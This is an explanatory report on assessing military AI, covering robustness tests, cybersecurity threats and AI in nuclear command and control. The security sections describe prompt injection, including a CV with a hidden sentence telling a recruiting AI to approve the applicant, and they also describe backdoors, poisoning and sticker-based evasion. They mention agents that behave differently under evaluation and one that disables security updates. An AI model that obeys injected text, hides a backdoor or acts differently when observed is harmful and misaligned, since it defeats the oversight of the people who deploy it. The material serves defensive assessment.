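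The test measured average precision, a score from 0 to 100 per cent that rises as a model finds more objects and falls as it makes more false detections. A detection counts as correct only if the model's box overlaps enough with the box a person drew. Overlap is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. With a required overlap of 50 per cent, the best model scored 29.3 per cent. For small objects seen from the air, no model reached 10 per cent on a stricter measure that averages results over required overlaps from 50 to 95 per cent.

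Some of these errors would matter little in battle. Models sometimes drew a box around a tank but left out the barrel. If the correct box is 9 metres by 3 and the model's box is 6 by 3, the overlap is 18/27, or 67 per cent. The detection then counts if the required overlap is 50 per cent but not if it is 70. A gunner would probably be satisfied with it. But the test was lenient in putting tanks, cars and buses into a single "vehicle" class, because a person would still have to judge which were dangerous.

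Extra training on civilian drone images raised the best model's score on aerial images from 18.7 to 25.8 per cent but lowered its score on ground images from 29.7 to 21.9 per cent. All the aerial images came from France and all the ground images from Norway, so the test can't separate the effect of camera angle from that of location. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that military training data are still essential. They don't specify what performance would be reasonable, because that depends on the operation.

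### Why organisations choose this scope

A robustness test produces a number with a known margin of error. If a model recognises 320 of 400 vehicles, its accuracy is 80 per cent, plus or minus about four percentage points. Nobody can give a comparable margin for the probability that the same model will contribute to a war. A poor robustness result also suggests a remedy, such as collecting more images taken from above.

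Engineers can repeat a test exactly if they simulate the conditions. Van Woerden and colleagues used the same random settings each time, so they tested every model on the same simulated snow. Outdoor tests are harder to repeat. The Pentagon guidebook points out that testers may be unable to recreate an input closely enough to get the same output from a brittle model.

Buyers can also compare suppliers by running their models on the same images. Kongsberg, Rheinmetall and Hensoldt, all arms or defence-electronics companies, took part in the European test. The comparison is fair only as long as none of the models has been trained on those images. Results from separate tests are much harder to compare because the tests may use different metrics, such as confidence, NAUC or AP.

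Finally, a buyer can write accuracy targets into a contract, for example 90 per cent on clear images and at least 60 per cent under each of ten listed kinds of camouflage, measured on images the supplier has never seen. A clause forbidding unintended escalation would be much harder to enforce.

But the wrong measure can make a contract harmful. The guidebook gives the hypothetical case of a chemical-weapon detector whose supplier earns more for detecting more attacks. Training would then penalise missed attacks so heavily that the device might raise too many false alarms to be usable. *Safe and Effective* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommends that programme offices keep revising their measures with testers and operators, because good technical results may not carry over to operations. It also recommends that contracts require suppliers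 to disclose which parts of a system use AI in ways that raise new concerns about reliability. Suppliers may regard their training data as a trade secret, so the guidebook suggests that the government could invite bids with different levels of data sharing. Buyers could then weigh a higher price for the data against cheaper and faster testing.

These advantages depend on doing the tests. Jack Shanahan, the Pentagon's first AI chief, warned in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* that competition with China could lead the US military to cut testing short and discover on the battlefield that its systems don't work as intended.

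### Testers choose the conditions in advance

A robustness test covers only the conditions its designers thought to include. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a weapon whose developers trained its model on many kinds of terrain but validated it only in temperate parts of Europe. Each adjustment to improve the model's European results could make it worse in the tropics, and the tests would show only the improvement. Enemies also adapt, so results against last year's netting are a poor guide to performance against next year's.

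One response is to test under a larger set of conditions and keep changing it. CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) lists 22 practices agreed on by American, Chinese, Indian and European experts, including a fresh search for hazards before a military uses a system in a new setting. According to the Pentagon guidebook, training data that mirror ordinary use may be counterproductive when a system must handle very rare events. Testers can likewise add examples of rare events to a test set that would otherwise contain few or none, provided they can name those events in advance.

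The guidebook describes runtime assurance as a way to handle conditions that nobody specified in advance. A monitor checks each input while the system is in use and switches to a simpler, more dependable model or to a person if the input looks unlike the training data.

Suppose a tenth of a model's inputs are unfamiliar, and the model is right 95 per cent of the time on familiar inputs and 25 per cent on unfamiliar ones. The monitor sends 80 per cent of unfamiliar inputs to the fallback, along with 5 per cent of familiar ones by mistake. The fallback is right 70 per cent of the time on both. With the monitor, accuracy on unfamiliar inputs rises from 25 to 61 per cent, but overall accuracy rises only from 88 to about 90 per cent, so the average alone might make the monitor seem hardly worthwhile.

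This is the best reply because it does not require a complete list of conditions. But it depends on the monitor recognising unfamiliar conditions, and the Air Force program's 90 per cent confidence shows that the model's confidence is a poor guide. Testers must also test the monitor, the fallback and the switch between them, as well as the model.

### Language models have open-ended inputs

An image classifier for 18 vehicles has 18 possible answers, and each test image has one correct answer. A language model that drafts plans can take almost any text as input, and many different plans may be acceptable. Even a standard form with 12 details and five options for each would allow about 244 million requests. Testing them all at one per second would take nearly eight years, and someone would still have to judge the answers.

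Judging AI-drafted courses of action takes expertise. Breaking Defense (2025) reported on DASH-2, an Air Force experiment in which AI drafted them. The errors were subtle, such as failing to choose the right kind of sensor for the weather. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* gives the example of an AI recommending an infrared-guided weapon when cloud would interfere with it. A reviewer who didn't check the forecast could miss this error.

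The Pentagon guidebook describes the testing of generative AI, which includes language models, as "still in its infancy". Testers may have to find out which tasks a model can do reliably, in addition to measuring its performance on the intended one. The CNAS practices call for special attention to language models, including how further training or a connection to outside documents affects them. Testers can also reword a request for a plan without changing its meaning and check whether the model's plan is still sound.

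Another response is to restrict what the AI is used for. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, an Air Force official named Cropsey argues that operators can check AI more easily in restricted uses because they still have a good idea of what the results should look like. Restricting use makes testing more manageable but gives up some of the flexibility that makes language models attractive. The restriction also has to be built into the software, because if officers can type anything into the system, testing it on approved tasks gives little evidence of how it will perform on others.

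### A robust system can do the wrong task

Robust image recognition would not help if the target list were wrong. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on reporting by the Los Angeles Times, reports that US forces probably struck a school in 2026 after missing a note that identified it as one. The reported failures included an ageing target database whose replacement is years behind schedule. A model that recognised the building correctly from every angle and in all weathers would have scored perfectly on a robustness test without correcting these failures.

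Success at one task can also encourage armed forces to use a system for others. *Beyond Targeting*, a study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes how an Army corps used Maven to do targeting work with 20 people, when the same work had taken 2,000 in 2003. It argues that decision-support systems can help with much more than targeting. But each new task needs its own test, because a system that finds launchers accurately may not accurately predict where an enemy unit will go next.

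Testers reply that their procedures already cover this. Under Pentagon policy, someone must approve a model and its data for a specific intended use, and validation checks whether the data fit that mission. A new mission should therefore trigger a new review. CNAS also recommends placing operators with developers early, which might reveal that the tool solves the wrong problem before anyone spends much money on it.

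That reply works only if a commander recognises that the use has changed and asks for the review. Testers can report that a system is unreliable for a task, but they don't decide whether to use it. The Pentagon guidebook leaves accountability for that decision outside test and evaluation.

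## Assessments centred on cybersecurity

A cybersecurity assessor starts with the enemy and works out what they want from a system, which parts of it they can reach and how much damage they could do from there, whereas someone testing robustness can treat enemy camouflage as one more difficult condition, like fog. The cybersecurity approach is much older than machine learning, and security agencies have mostly extended it to AI rather than developing a new one.

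### How a security assessment proceeds

The assessor first lists the assets worth protecting. For a target-recognition model, these include the training images, the model itself and the detections it sends to analysts. The assessor then describes the likely adversaries, such as a foreign intelligence service or a disgruntled employee, and the access each could gain. Finally, they judge possible attacks by their effect on three security objectives. Confidentiality means outsiders can't learn protected information. Integrity means nobody can alter the data or the system's behaviour without permission, and availability means the system works when its users need it.

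| | Training data | Model | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | An intruder learns which vehicles the army has photographed | A rival copies the model and studies its weaknesses | An enemy learns which of its launchers the army has found |
| Integrity | Someone plants mislabelled images, so the model learns a false pattern | A supplier hides a trigger that changes the model's answers | An enemy disguises a launcher so that the model reports a lorry |
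| Availability | Corrupted data make the trained model useless | An intruder deletes or locks the model | An overloaded system delivers its answers too late |

The standard American classification of such attacks, NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts them by the type of AI, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The capabilities include controlling some of the training data, controlling the inputs a model receives in use, and sending it queries and reading the answers. Disconnecting a military network from the internet blocks most outside queries, but it does not stop an enemy from controlling inputs, for example by painting a vehicle that a drone later photographs.

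A "white-box" attacker has full knowledge of a system, while a "black-box" attacker knows little or nothing about how it works. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical, but testers use white-box attacks to see how a system would fare against the worst possible adversary. An army that flies its model on drones over enemy territory has another reason to test this way, since the enemy may recover a crashed drone with the model on board.

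### The main classes of attack

Poisoning attacks happen during training. Some degrade the whole model, while others make it wrong about only a few chosen cases. A backdoor is a kind of poisoning that makes a model misbehave when a particular pattern appears in its input. The model can still pass an accuracy test on 10,000 images if none of them contains the pattern.

Evasion attacks alter the input to a trained model, for example by disguising a launcher. Privacy attacks extract information about the model or its training data. For example, an attacker may be able to work out whether a particular record was in the training set, which could reveal that an intelligence service had photographed a secret missile. Energy-latency attacks slow a system down with inputs that take unusually long to process.

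Language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker writes text that the model treats as an instruction. Even an attacker who is not a user can place the text in a web page, an email or a document that the model will read later. Vassilev and colleagues also list a fourth kind of security violation for generative AI, misuse, in which someone gets around the restrictions a developer placed on a model.

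Any of the components may arrive already compromised. Vassilev and colleagues call this a supply-chain attack, which is different from the "supply-chain risk" label that the Pentagon gave the AI company Anthropic.

### Why an AI flaw is hard to patch

Engineers usually repair ordinary software by correcting the faulty code and sending the correction to every user. A trained model has no equivalent line of code, because its behaviour depends on a very large number of values that training has adjusted together. Retraining it to resist one deceptive pattern can therefore make it less accurate on ordinary images.

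David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains the difference by comparing two attacks that look alike in his December 2025 article, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. SQL is a language for querying databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a command into a field meant for something harmless, such as a name, and the database runs it. Developers can prevent this by sending the query and the field's contents separately, so the database never treats the contents as a command.

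A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. In David C's example, a job applicant hides a sentence in a CV telling the recruiter's AI to approve the application. Developers can train the model to give priority to their own instructions, or mark the CV clearly as data, but both measures only make the attack less likely to work. Blocking known phrases helps even less, because an attacker can reword them.

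David C thinks prompt injection may never be fixed as thoroughly as SQL injection. That is an expert's judgement about current language models, and a new design could prove him wrong. Vassilev and colleagues give more general reasons for caution. Nobody has proved that the widely used machine-learning algorithms are secure under stated conditions, as cryptographers have for some of their methods. Detecting deceptive inputs is not an easier defence, since one theoretical result shows that it is as hard as classifying them correctly. Formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove that a program behaves as specified, could provide guarantees, but researchers have yet to make it practical for today's large models.

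Backdoors pose a similar problem for buyers. They can survive later safety training, so an army can't assume that further training will remove them from a suspect model. Inspecting the model may not help either, because people can't read its internal values as they can read source code.

Designers can limit the damage from hidden instructions. David C favours the rule that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. Under this rule, a model that summarises captured enemy documents could not search classified files or send orders. The army would be much safer, but the model could not compare the documents with the army's own intelligence. If the remaining risk is too high, David C suggests that a language model may be unsuitable for the task.

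AI systems also contain plenty of conventional software, such as operating systems and login services, which engineers can patch in the usual way.

### American guidance and law

NIST's voluntary classification gives engineers and officials a common vocabulary and describes the known defences and their weaknesses. Vassilev and colleagues let each organisation set its own risk tolerance, and leave attacks on the surrounding computer platform to conventional cybersecurity. They also exclude failures that involve no attacker, such as inaccuracy.

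The US Department of Defense has a more detailed procedure in its *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (DoD, 2025), which adapts the process that all of its computer systems already go through. The owner of an AI system decides how much confidentiality, integrity and availability it needs, based on its mission and the information it handles. The owner then selects controls, which are safeguards such as access limits, audit logs and checks on where the training data came from. The guide includes tables that match threats at each stage of a system's life with suitable controls. It relies heavily on ATLAS, a framework of threats to AI systems from the non-profit MITRE.

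The procedure requires a full security authorisation for the computers that run the model. The model undergoes a separate assessment, and the results go into the same file. An authorising official then decides whether the system may operate. If a scan finds a serious vulnerability that the team can't fix before deployment, the official can refuse permission, or grant it with a written justification and a plan for dealing with the problem. When engineers fix the computers, they have to test the model again in case the repair has affected it.

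Much of this is advice, and the binding requirements come from older instructions that the guide cites. DoD organisations choose which controls are appropriate and feasible and set their own risk tolerance, but they may not skip steps or accept unmanageable risks. Two commands could therefore run the same model with different safeguards. The guide expressly sets no expectations for performance and refers readers to other documents for those. The department has a separate voluntary guide to wider risks, the *Defense AI Guide on Risk*.

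Two months after the tailoring guide appeared, the Department of War (2025), as the department now calls itself, announced a new five-phase approach to cybersecurity risk in general, which includes continuous monitoring of systems.

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), part of the annual defence policy act, is a later, firmer measure that requires a department-wide policy on AI cybersecurity. The policy must address prompt injection, model tampering, data leakage and several other threats, and cover staff training as well as technical protection. It was due 180 days after enactment, in mid-June 2026. The act also required a report to Congress by 31 August on how well current practices work, including the risks from AI software that staff use without authorisation. That report was still pending three weeks before it was due, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon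 is cutting red tape*.

Suppliers will face requirements too. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) calls for a security framework for the AI the department buys, and for weighing the costs of each requirement against its benefits. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that the department must write this framework into its contract rules and contractor certification scheme.

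The same act provides for broader assessment separately, through a framework covering performance, testing, security and ethics. According to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025), this framework is due in June 2027, a year after the cybersecurity policy.

### Allied guidance on AI agents

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out actions, such as running software or sending messages. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) is joint advice on agents from six cyber agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The US National Security Agency, one of the six, specified that the advice covers critical infrastructure, including the defence sector (NSA, 2026).

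The agencies worry most about privileges. In one of their scenarios, an organisation gives an agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses, and can then change contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look normal because a trusted agent made every change. Security specialists call such an agent a "confused deputy", a privileged system that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them.

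The agencies advise organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They leave it to each organisation to fit this advice into its own security model. This is a severe restriction for armed forces, and the agencies observe that agents already support mission-critical capabilities in defence. A commander who followed the advice strictly could let an agent file maintenance reports but probably not choose surveillance targets.

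The advice also covers risks other than deliberate attack. For example, an agent told to keep a server running as long as possible might disable security updates to avoid restarting it. Vassilev and colleagues would leave out this kind of accident because it involves no attack, so even two official security documents differ on what the subject includes.

### Testing against an attacker who adapts

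A model's score on a security test depends heavily on how hard the testers try to break it. AgentDojo, a public test framework that Vassilev and colleagues describe, measures how easily prompt injection can hijack an agent. The agent uses outside tools that return data containing malicious instructions, and testers can count how often it obeys them. A low count is evidence of security only against the attacks in the test.

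Real attackers switch methods when one fails. *Technical, Organisational, And Strategic Dimensions In Defence-Critical Contexts*, a journal article on military AI security, cites research in which attacks that adapted to a language model's responses did significantly better than simpler ones. Vassilev and colleagues therefore want researchers to try to break the defences they propose. Many new defences look powerful at first but soon fail against an attack their inventors did not foresee. Research teams also make different assumptions about the attacker, so a buyer often can't compare their results.

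Persistence has a large effect too. Suppose a defence stops 99 per cent of attempts, and each attempt has the same independent chance of success. The probability that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

If each attempt has a 99 per cent chance of failing, the chance of at least one success is about 10 per cent over 10 attempts and about 87 per cent over 200. A security team that notices the early failures and locks the attacker out after 10 attempts therefore greatly reduces the risk from an attacker who would otherwise make 200. This is why David C recommends recording a model's failed actions as well as its successful ones. The calculation understates the risk because a real attacker learns from each failure.

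Physical attacks give the defender fewer warnings. The journal article reports that the US Army Research Laboratory showed how stickers on vehicles could stop AI systems from recognising the vehicles as military targets, in both towns and forests. Such an attack leaves no failed login or unusual query, so the defender may learn of it only when a person looks at the same picture.

### Why security agencies prefer this scope

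Security agencies can assess AI using a procedure they already have. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners argue that AI runs on ordinary hardware, software and networks, so organisations should manage its security within their existing frameworks. The Pentagon can add a model's test results to an authorisation file that its officials know how to read. A body that wanted to assess how AI affects relations between states would first have to persuade someone to create a procedure.

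Responsibility for cybersecurity risks is also clearer. Under the Pentagon's process, a named official approves or refuses each system, and each unresolved weakness goes into a plan that makes someone responsible for fixing it. No comparable official is responsible for the risk that a weapon will alarm a rival government.

This clarity is greatest when the official signs, however. The tailoring guide divides the work of securing data and models among seven groups, including data scientists, lawyers and end users. According to the journal article, the real difficulty lies in the connections between such groups, particularly in large hierarchical organisations. A data scientist may know that some images came from an unreliable source, while the cybersecurity team knows only that the files passed a scan. The official could then approve a poisoned model even though both had done their jobs.

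Security specialists can also study a human opponent. They can read about past intrusions, consider what a particular intelligence service would want, and hire people to act as its attackers. Assessors looking for unintended failures have no opponent whose motives might narrow the search. AI agents weaken the security specialists' advantage because the agent itself may devise the harmful plan. The allied agencies warn that agents may also behave differently during an evaluation, so testers may not see what an agent would do in use.

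### Secure systems can still do harm

A target-recognition system may mistake tractors for tanks even if no one has tampered with it. Defences can add to such errors. Vassilev and colleagues note that models optimised to resist deception may become less accurate, and they advise organisations to measure accuracy and resistance together and decide which trade-off suits the use. A cybersecurity team that sees only the results for resistance can't make that decision.

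Security also has little bearing on whether a use is lawful. Suppose an authorised officer uses a secure system to find a group of fighters, then orders a strike that will kill far more civilians than the military advantage could justify. The attack is unlawful even though the system has met all three security objectives. The audit logs might later show investigators who gave the order and what the officer could see.

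A secure and accurate system may also be destabilising. If it can reliably track another country's missile launchers, that country may fear losing them and be tempted to use them early. Better security might then increase the danger by making the tracking more dependable.

An assessment can reasonably cover only cybersecurity, because other parts of a defence ministry review law, safety and performance. This narrow scope becomes misleading when a buyer or a minister takes a security authorisation as proof that a system is safe to use.

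### From a cyber weakness to escalation

Security and international stability are harder to separate than this division of labour implies. In *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI-enabled military systems*, a commentary for the European Leadership Network, a defence and security think tank, Saltini (2024) argues that cyber weaknesses can themselves lead to escalation. She is concerned mainly with AI in conventional forces. Governments are cautious about putting AI into nuclear command, but conventional surveillance and intelligence systems can feed information into nuclear command.

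In her first route, an attacker corrupts an AI system that helps monitor an opponent. The false information passes to other systems and reaches leaders, who believe an attack is coming or misread what the opponent is doing, and respond to a threat that does not exist. In the second, the ability to blind or mislead an opponent in this way may tempt one side to strike first. In the third, an attack spreads through closely connected military networks and disables much of a country's conventional force. Its leaders might then consider a limited nuclear strike as a last resort to restore deterrence.

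An invented calculation shows why the attacker's timing matters. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each year that an enemy corrupts a surveillance system. There is a 10 per cent chance that the false picture reaches leaders unchallenged, a 10 per cent chance that this happens during a crisis, and a 10 per cent chance that the leaders then use force. If these chances are independent, the annual risk is

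0.05 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00005, or 5 in 100,000.

But Saltini expects adversaries to look for weaknesses especially in the period before a conflict. If every such attack came during a crisis, the risk would be 5 in 10,000, ten times as high. There is no reason to expect accidental faults to be more common during a crisis.

Saltini describes a plausible mechanism but gives no actual case or estimate of its likelihood. She also writes that attacking AI often takes less expertise and fewer resources than building it. This is convincing for disguising a vehicle but less so for poisoning a secret training set, which requires access that few outsiders have. Several things would also have to go wrong after the intrusion, since analysts might compare the false picture with satellite images or a second radar, and leaders might wait.

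She recommends that states measure how a cyber weakness would affect the particular area where they use AI. The same flaw would then receive a much worse score in a system that watches for attacks than in one that orders spare parts. The Pentagon's process partly does this, because the system's owner considers the mission when setting security objectives, and the tailoring guide recommends reviewing a system's outputs at least each time it comes up for re-authorisation. But those outputs may pass through several other systems with different owners before they reach anyone who could start a war. Someone would have to trace that path, and the official who authorises the first system may not know where it ends.

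Saltini also wants people to oversee these systems and to be able to return to manual control if something looks wrong. That would help only if the staff noticed the deception and could still do the work themselves. The journal article cites recent research suggesting that people lose skill at tasks they frequently hand to AI.

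## AI in nuclear command and control

An assessor of nuclear command and control starts with an outcome, usually the mistaken use of a nuclear weapon, and works back through the people and machines that could contribute to it. Robustness and security tests provide part of the evidence, but the assessor also needs to know how officers handle a warning, what leaders can find out before they decide, and how a rival would respond.

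Shanahan (2025), the former Pentagon AI chief, notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate systems for nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Many ordinary sensors, networks and intelligence tools, including Maven, also influence what nuclear commanders believe. Shanahan thinks no current simulation can capture how all these systems would behave in a real crisis, and he considers exercises and war games crucial but insufficient.

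The assessor also has to know which weapons a country has. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, gives the example of missiles in fixed silos. An enemy could destroy them in a first strike, so a government may plan to launch them on warning, before the enemy's warheads explode. A false warning is then much more dangerous than it would be for a country that keeps its weapons on submarines and can wait before responding. Two countries could therefore use the same warning software, with the same error rate, and face very different risks.

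### The five functions

Shanahan takes five functions of nuclear command and control from US doctrine. For each function, the table gives an example of what AI could do, how it could fail, and who could notice the failure.

| Function | What AI could do | How it could fail | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force management: assigning, training, deploying, maintaining and supplying nuclear forces | Predict which parts are about to fail | It overlooks a worn part | Mechanics and inspectors, usually before any harm |
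| Planning: preparing and changing plans for nuclear use | Find the best flight path for a cruise missile | It relies on outdated information about defences | Planners, who have weeks or months to check |
| Situation monitoring: collecting and assessing information on forces, targets and world events | Detect launches and combine sensor data | It reports an attack that is not happening, or misses a real one | Watch officers, who have minutes |
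| Decision-making: assessment, review and consultation on nuclear use | Summarise intelligence and list options | It invents a fact or omits an option | Advisers and the leader, if they have another source of information |
| Force direction: carrying out decisions to launch, stop, destroy or disable weapons | Route orders around damaged networks | It delays or corrupts an order | Crews who check that an order is genuine |

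Mistakes in force management are generally the easiest to catch. Lin also suggests using AI to help screen people who work with nuclear weapons, since the Pentagon already evaluates them continuously for signs of unreliability, such as financial trouble or alcohol misuse. Software could flag worrying information for a person to review. The reviewer would catch mistaken flags but might not check people the software had missed.

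Planners can check a flight path against a map, but a paragraph written by a language model is harder to trace, especially after other people have copied from it. Shanahan worries that text generated for a non-nuclear purpose could end up in a nuclear assessment without anyone knowing where it came from. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

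In situation monitoring, the people who should notice an error may also help to cause it. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) describes VRYAN, a Soviet computer program meant to show leaders when they needed to strike first by comparing American and Soviet strength. Soviet leaders already feared that the United States was seeking the ability to win with a first strike. Intelligence officers tended to submit data that fitted this view, and the program's assessments then reinforced it. A test of the software alone would have missed this problem, because the bias was in the data people chose to enter.

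Governments reserve decision-making for people more firmly than any other function, but a person at the end of the process may have little to contribute. Lin imagines a fully automated chain that begins with satellite and radar data and ends with a confident recommendation to the national leader. A human is still "in the loop" but has only the information that the machine provides.

Automation in one function can also change the risk in another. The Soviet Union developed a system called Perimeter to ensure it could retaliate if a first strike killed its leaders. According to most accounts, officers would switch it on in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions and it could not reach the General Staff, it would pass launch authority to duty officers in a bunker. Former officials disagree about how automatic it was and whether the military ever fully deployed it. Horowitz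 and his co-authors explain that it was meant to relieve Soviet leaders of the pressure to launch on an ambiguous warning, since they could count on retaliation even if they waited and died. An assessor who looked only at force direction would see a dangerous delegation of authority and miss the extra time it gave leaders to decide.

### A false-alarm calculation

Suppose a warning system examines 10,000 sensor events a year, such as flashes and heat signatures, and wrongly classifies 1 in 10,000 as an attack. The chance of a real attack is 1 in 1,000 a year, and the system detects 99 per cent of attacks. If *n* is the number of events, *f* the false-alarm rate, *a* the yearly chance of attack and *d* the detection rate, then

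chance that an alarm is real = *ad* / (*ad* + *nf*).

| | Original system | Ten times fewer false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms a year (*nf*) | 1 | 0.1 |
| Real alarms a year (*ad*) | 0.00099 | 0.00099 |
| Chance that an alarm is real | About 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 100 |

Attacks are so rare that any given alarm is almost certainly false, even if the system is "99 per cent accurate". After a tenfold improvement, 99 alarms out of 100 would still be false. A leader who hears the accuracy figure might wrongly assume that an alarm is 99 per cent certain to be real.

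Better detection would hardly change these odds. Raising the detection rate from 99 to 99.9 per cent would increase real alarms only from 0.00099 to 0.000999 a year, but it would reduce missed attacks from one in 100,000 years to one in a million. Horowitz and colleagues report that US officials worried mainly about false alarms, while Chinese officials worried more about missing an attack that could disarm them. A Chinese engineer might therefore reasonably choose a more sensitive setting that an American engineer would reject.

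The evidence for the three rates varies widely in quality. Engineers can measure the false-alarm rate on ordinary events, but to show with 95 per cent confidence that it is below 1 in 100,000, they would need about 300,000 events without a false alarm, or 30 years of data. The detection rate is harder to establish because nobody has recordings of large nuclear attacks. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, points out that developers would have to train warning systems on simulated data. The chance of an attack is a guess. If it were 1 in 10,000 a year instead of 1 in 1,000, only about 1 in 1,000 of the improved system's alarms would be real.

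### What the calculation leaves out

Governments can use a second kind of sensor to check the first. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the first system's alarms is real, and a radar detects 99 per cent of real attacks but wrongly confirms 1 in 1,000 false alarms. If the radar's errors are independent of the first system's, about half of the alarms that both report will be real. But if 1 in 10 false alarms has a cause that triggers both sensors, the proportion falls to about 1 in 100.

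Errors in warning data sometimes have a shared cause. In November 1979, someone loaded a training tape into a working US warning computer, which then reported an attack. Lin argues that an AI combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have treated the attack as real, because a realistic training tape contains everything the sensors would report in a real one. Someone had to look beyond the sensor data to recognise the mistake.

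According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), leaders have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to verify an incoming strike and decide on a response. Hypersonic glide weapons, which manoeuvre around sensors and defences, could reduce this to less than ten minutes. Faster software might recover some of that time. For example, if warning comes 20 minutes before impact and checking takes 12, leaders have 8 minutes to decide. Software that cut the checking to 9 minutes would give them 11. But if warning came only 9 minutes before impact, even the faster check would leave them no time to decide.

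Automation bias could cancel out the benefit of a system that produces fewer false alarms. Suppose the original system produces one false alarm a year and officers wrongly accept 1 in 1,000, or one every 1,000 years on average. The improved system produces one every ten years, but officers trust it more and accept 1 in 20. They would then accept a false alarm every 200 years on average, five times as often. The improvement helps only if the officers' error rate rises less than tenfold. Officers would need drills to practise identifying false alarms, because one who served for three years with the improved system would have about a 74 per cent chance of never seeing one.

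Stanislav Petrov is the best-known example of an officer rejecting a machine's warning. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles with its highest level of confidence. Petrov put the odds of a real attack at about even and reported a malfunction. Horowitz and his co-authors note that his screen flashed "launch" and "missile strike", although the satellite had detected only flashes of light. A display that read "flash" might have encouraged more caution, but the officer would have needed extra time to interpret it.

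The calculation also treats the chance of attack as constant, although it rises in a crisis. If the chance were 1 in 20 during one tense month, an alarm from the original system would have about a 37 per cent chance of being real. Leaders could reasonably take it much more seriously than the same alarm in a quiet year. But if a country responded to a false alarm by preparing its missiles, its rival might detect this and think it was planning to strike first, because preparing to retaliate can look much the same.

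### Deciding which uses to allow

Lin sets out six conditions that make a use of AI less risky. The table shows how they apply to a maintenance tool and an attack-warning system.

| Condition | Predicting which parts will fail | Judging whether an attack is under way |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes have minor consequences | Usually | No |
| Companies are developing something similar | Yes | No close equivalent |
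| People have time to review the output | Yes | Only minutes |
| Someone can check the output against a clear right answer | Yes, by inspecting the part | Possibly not until warheads are due to land |
| Everything else can work without the AI | Yes | Only if staff keep another way of doing the job |
| Safeguards limit the worst result | Inspections | Other sensors and human confirmation, if they are independent |

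Lin does not combine the conditions into a score because they measure different things, but he suggests that the more conditions a use meets, the more likely it is to make sense. Counting conditions is a useful first check, but a system could meet five of them and still be a bad idea if its mistakes could start a war.

Lin's conditions help officials choose uses, but they do not show how well a particular system works. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, a policy memo, proposes a standard set of tests for AI in NC3 and in the maintenance of nuclear warheads. It covers three hazards:

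- Confabulation, in which a generative model confidently presents false information. Testers would measure this under a wide range of realistic conditions, with data like those the system would use in service, some of them probably secret.
- Excessive trust by operators. Testers would put the system in front of real operators, including tired, distracted or pressured ones.
- Attacks on the system. Testers would simulate known attacks and observe how both the AI and its operators behave.

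Several Pentagon offices and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains US warheads, would write the framework. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office and US Strategic Command, which directs US nuclear forces, would then apply it. The memo also recommends giving DARPA and the AI office seats on the Nuclear Weapons Council, where senior officials approve trade-offs in nuclear programmes. The council would then discuss AI risks alongside decisions about warheads and missiles.

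The tests with tired operators are the most valuable part of the proposal, because they could measure how often people accept a false alarm. The framework has no comparable test for a rival's reaction, although the memo acknowledges that using AI to track other countries' nuclear forces could provoke an arms race. The framework also concentrates on generative AI. Confabulation is a serious concern for a language model that summarises intelligence but matters little for a rule-based program that classifies heat signatures. The memo sets no pass mark, so officials would still have to decide how many errors to tolerate.

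### Why the assessments disagree

Some apparent disagreements are about what counts as AI. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems. Mishra and Reiner (2025) wrote the same month, in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, that AI had been integral to nuclear weapons systems for decades. Their primer for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, counts older programs that follow fixed rules as AI. For example, it draws on a 2024 paper from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) to describe rule-based software that identifies missile launches and reports them to human operators. Shanahan appears to mean newer machine-learning systems.

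There is little public evidence about the newer systems. Mishra and Reiner cite Pathfinder, which combines data from more than 300 sensors for the command that watches North American airspace. They also cite US Army research on machine learning for coalition operations, which has no obvious connection to nuclear weapons. Lin says it is not publicly known how any country uses AI for any specific purpose in nuclear command and control. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp argued in their 2024 article *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* that such uses would bring opportunities and risks. In War on the Rocks in 2026, they described nuclear AI as "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, though work on NC3 cybersecurity continued.

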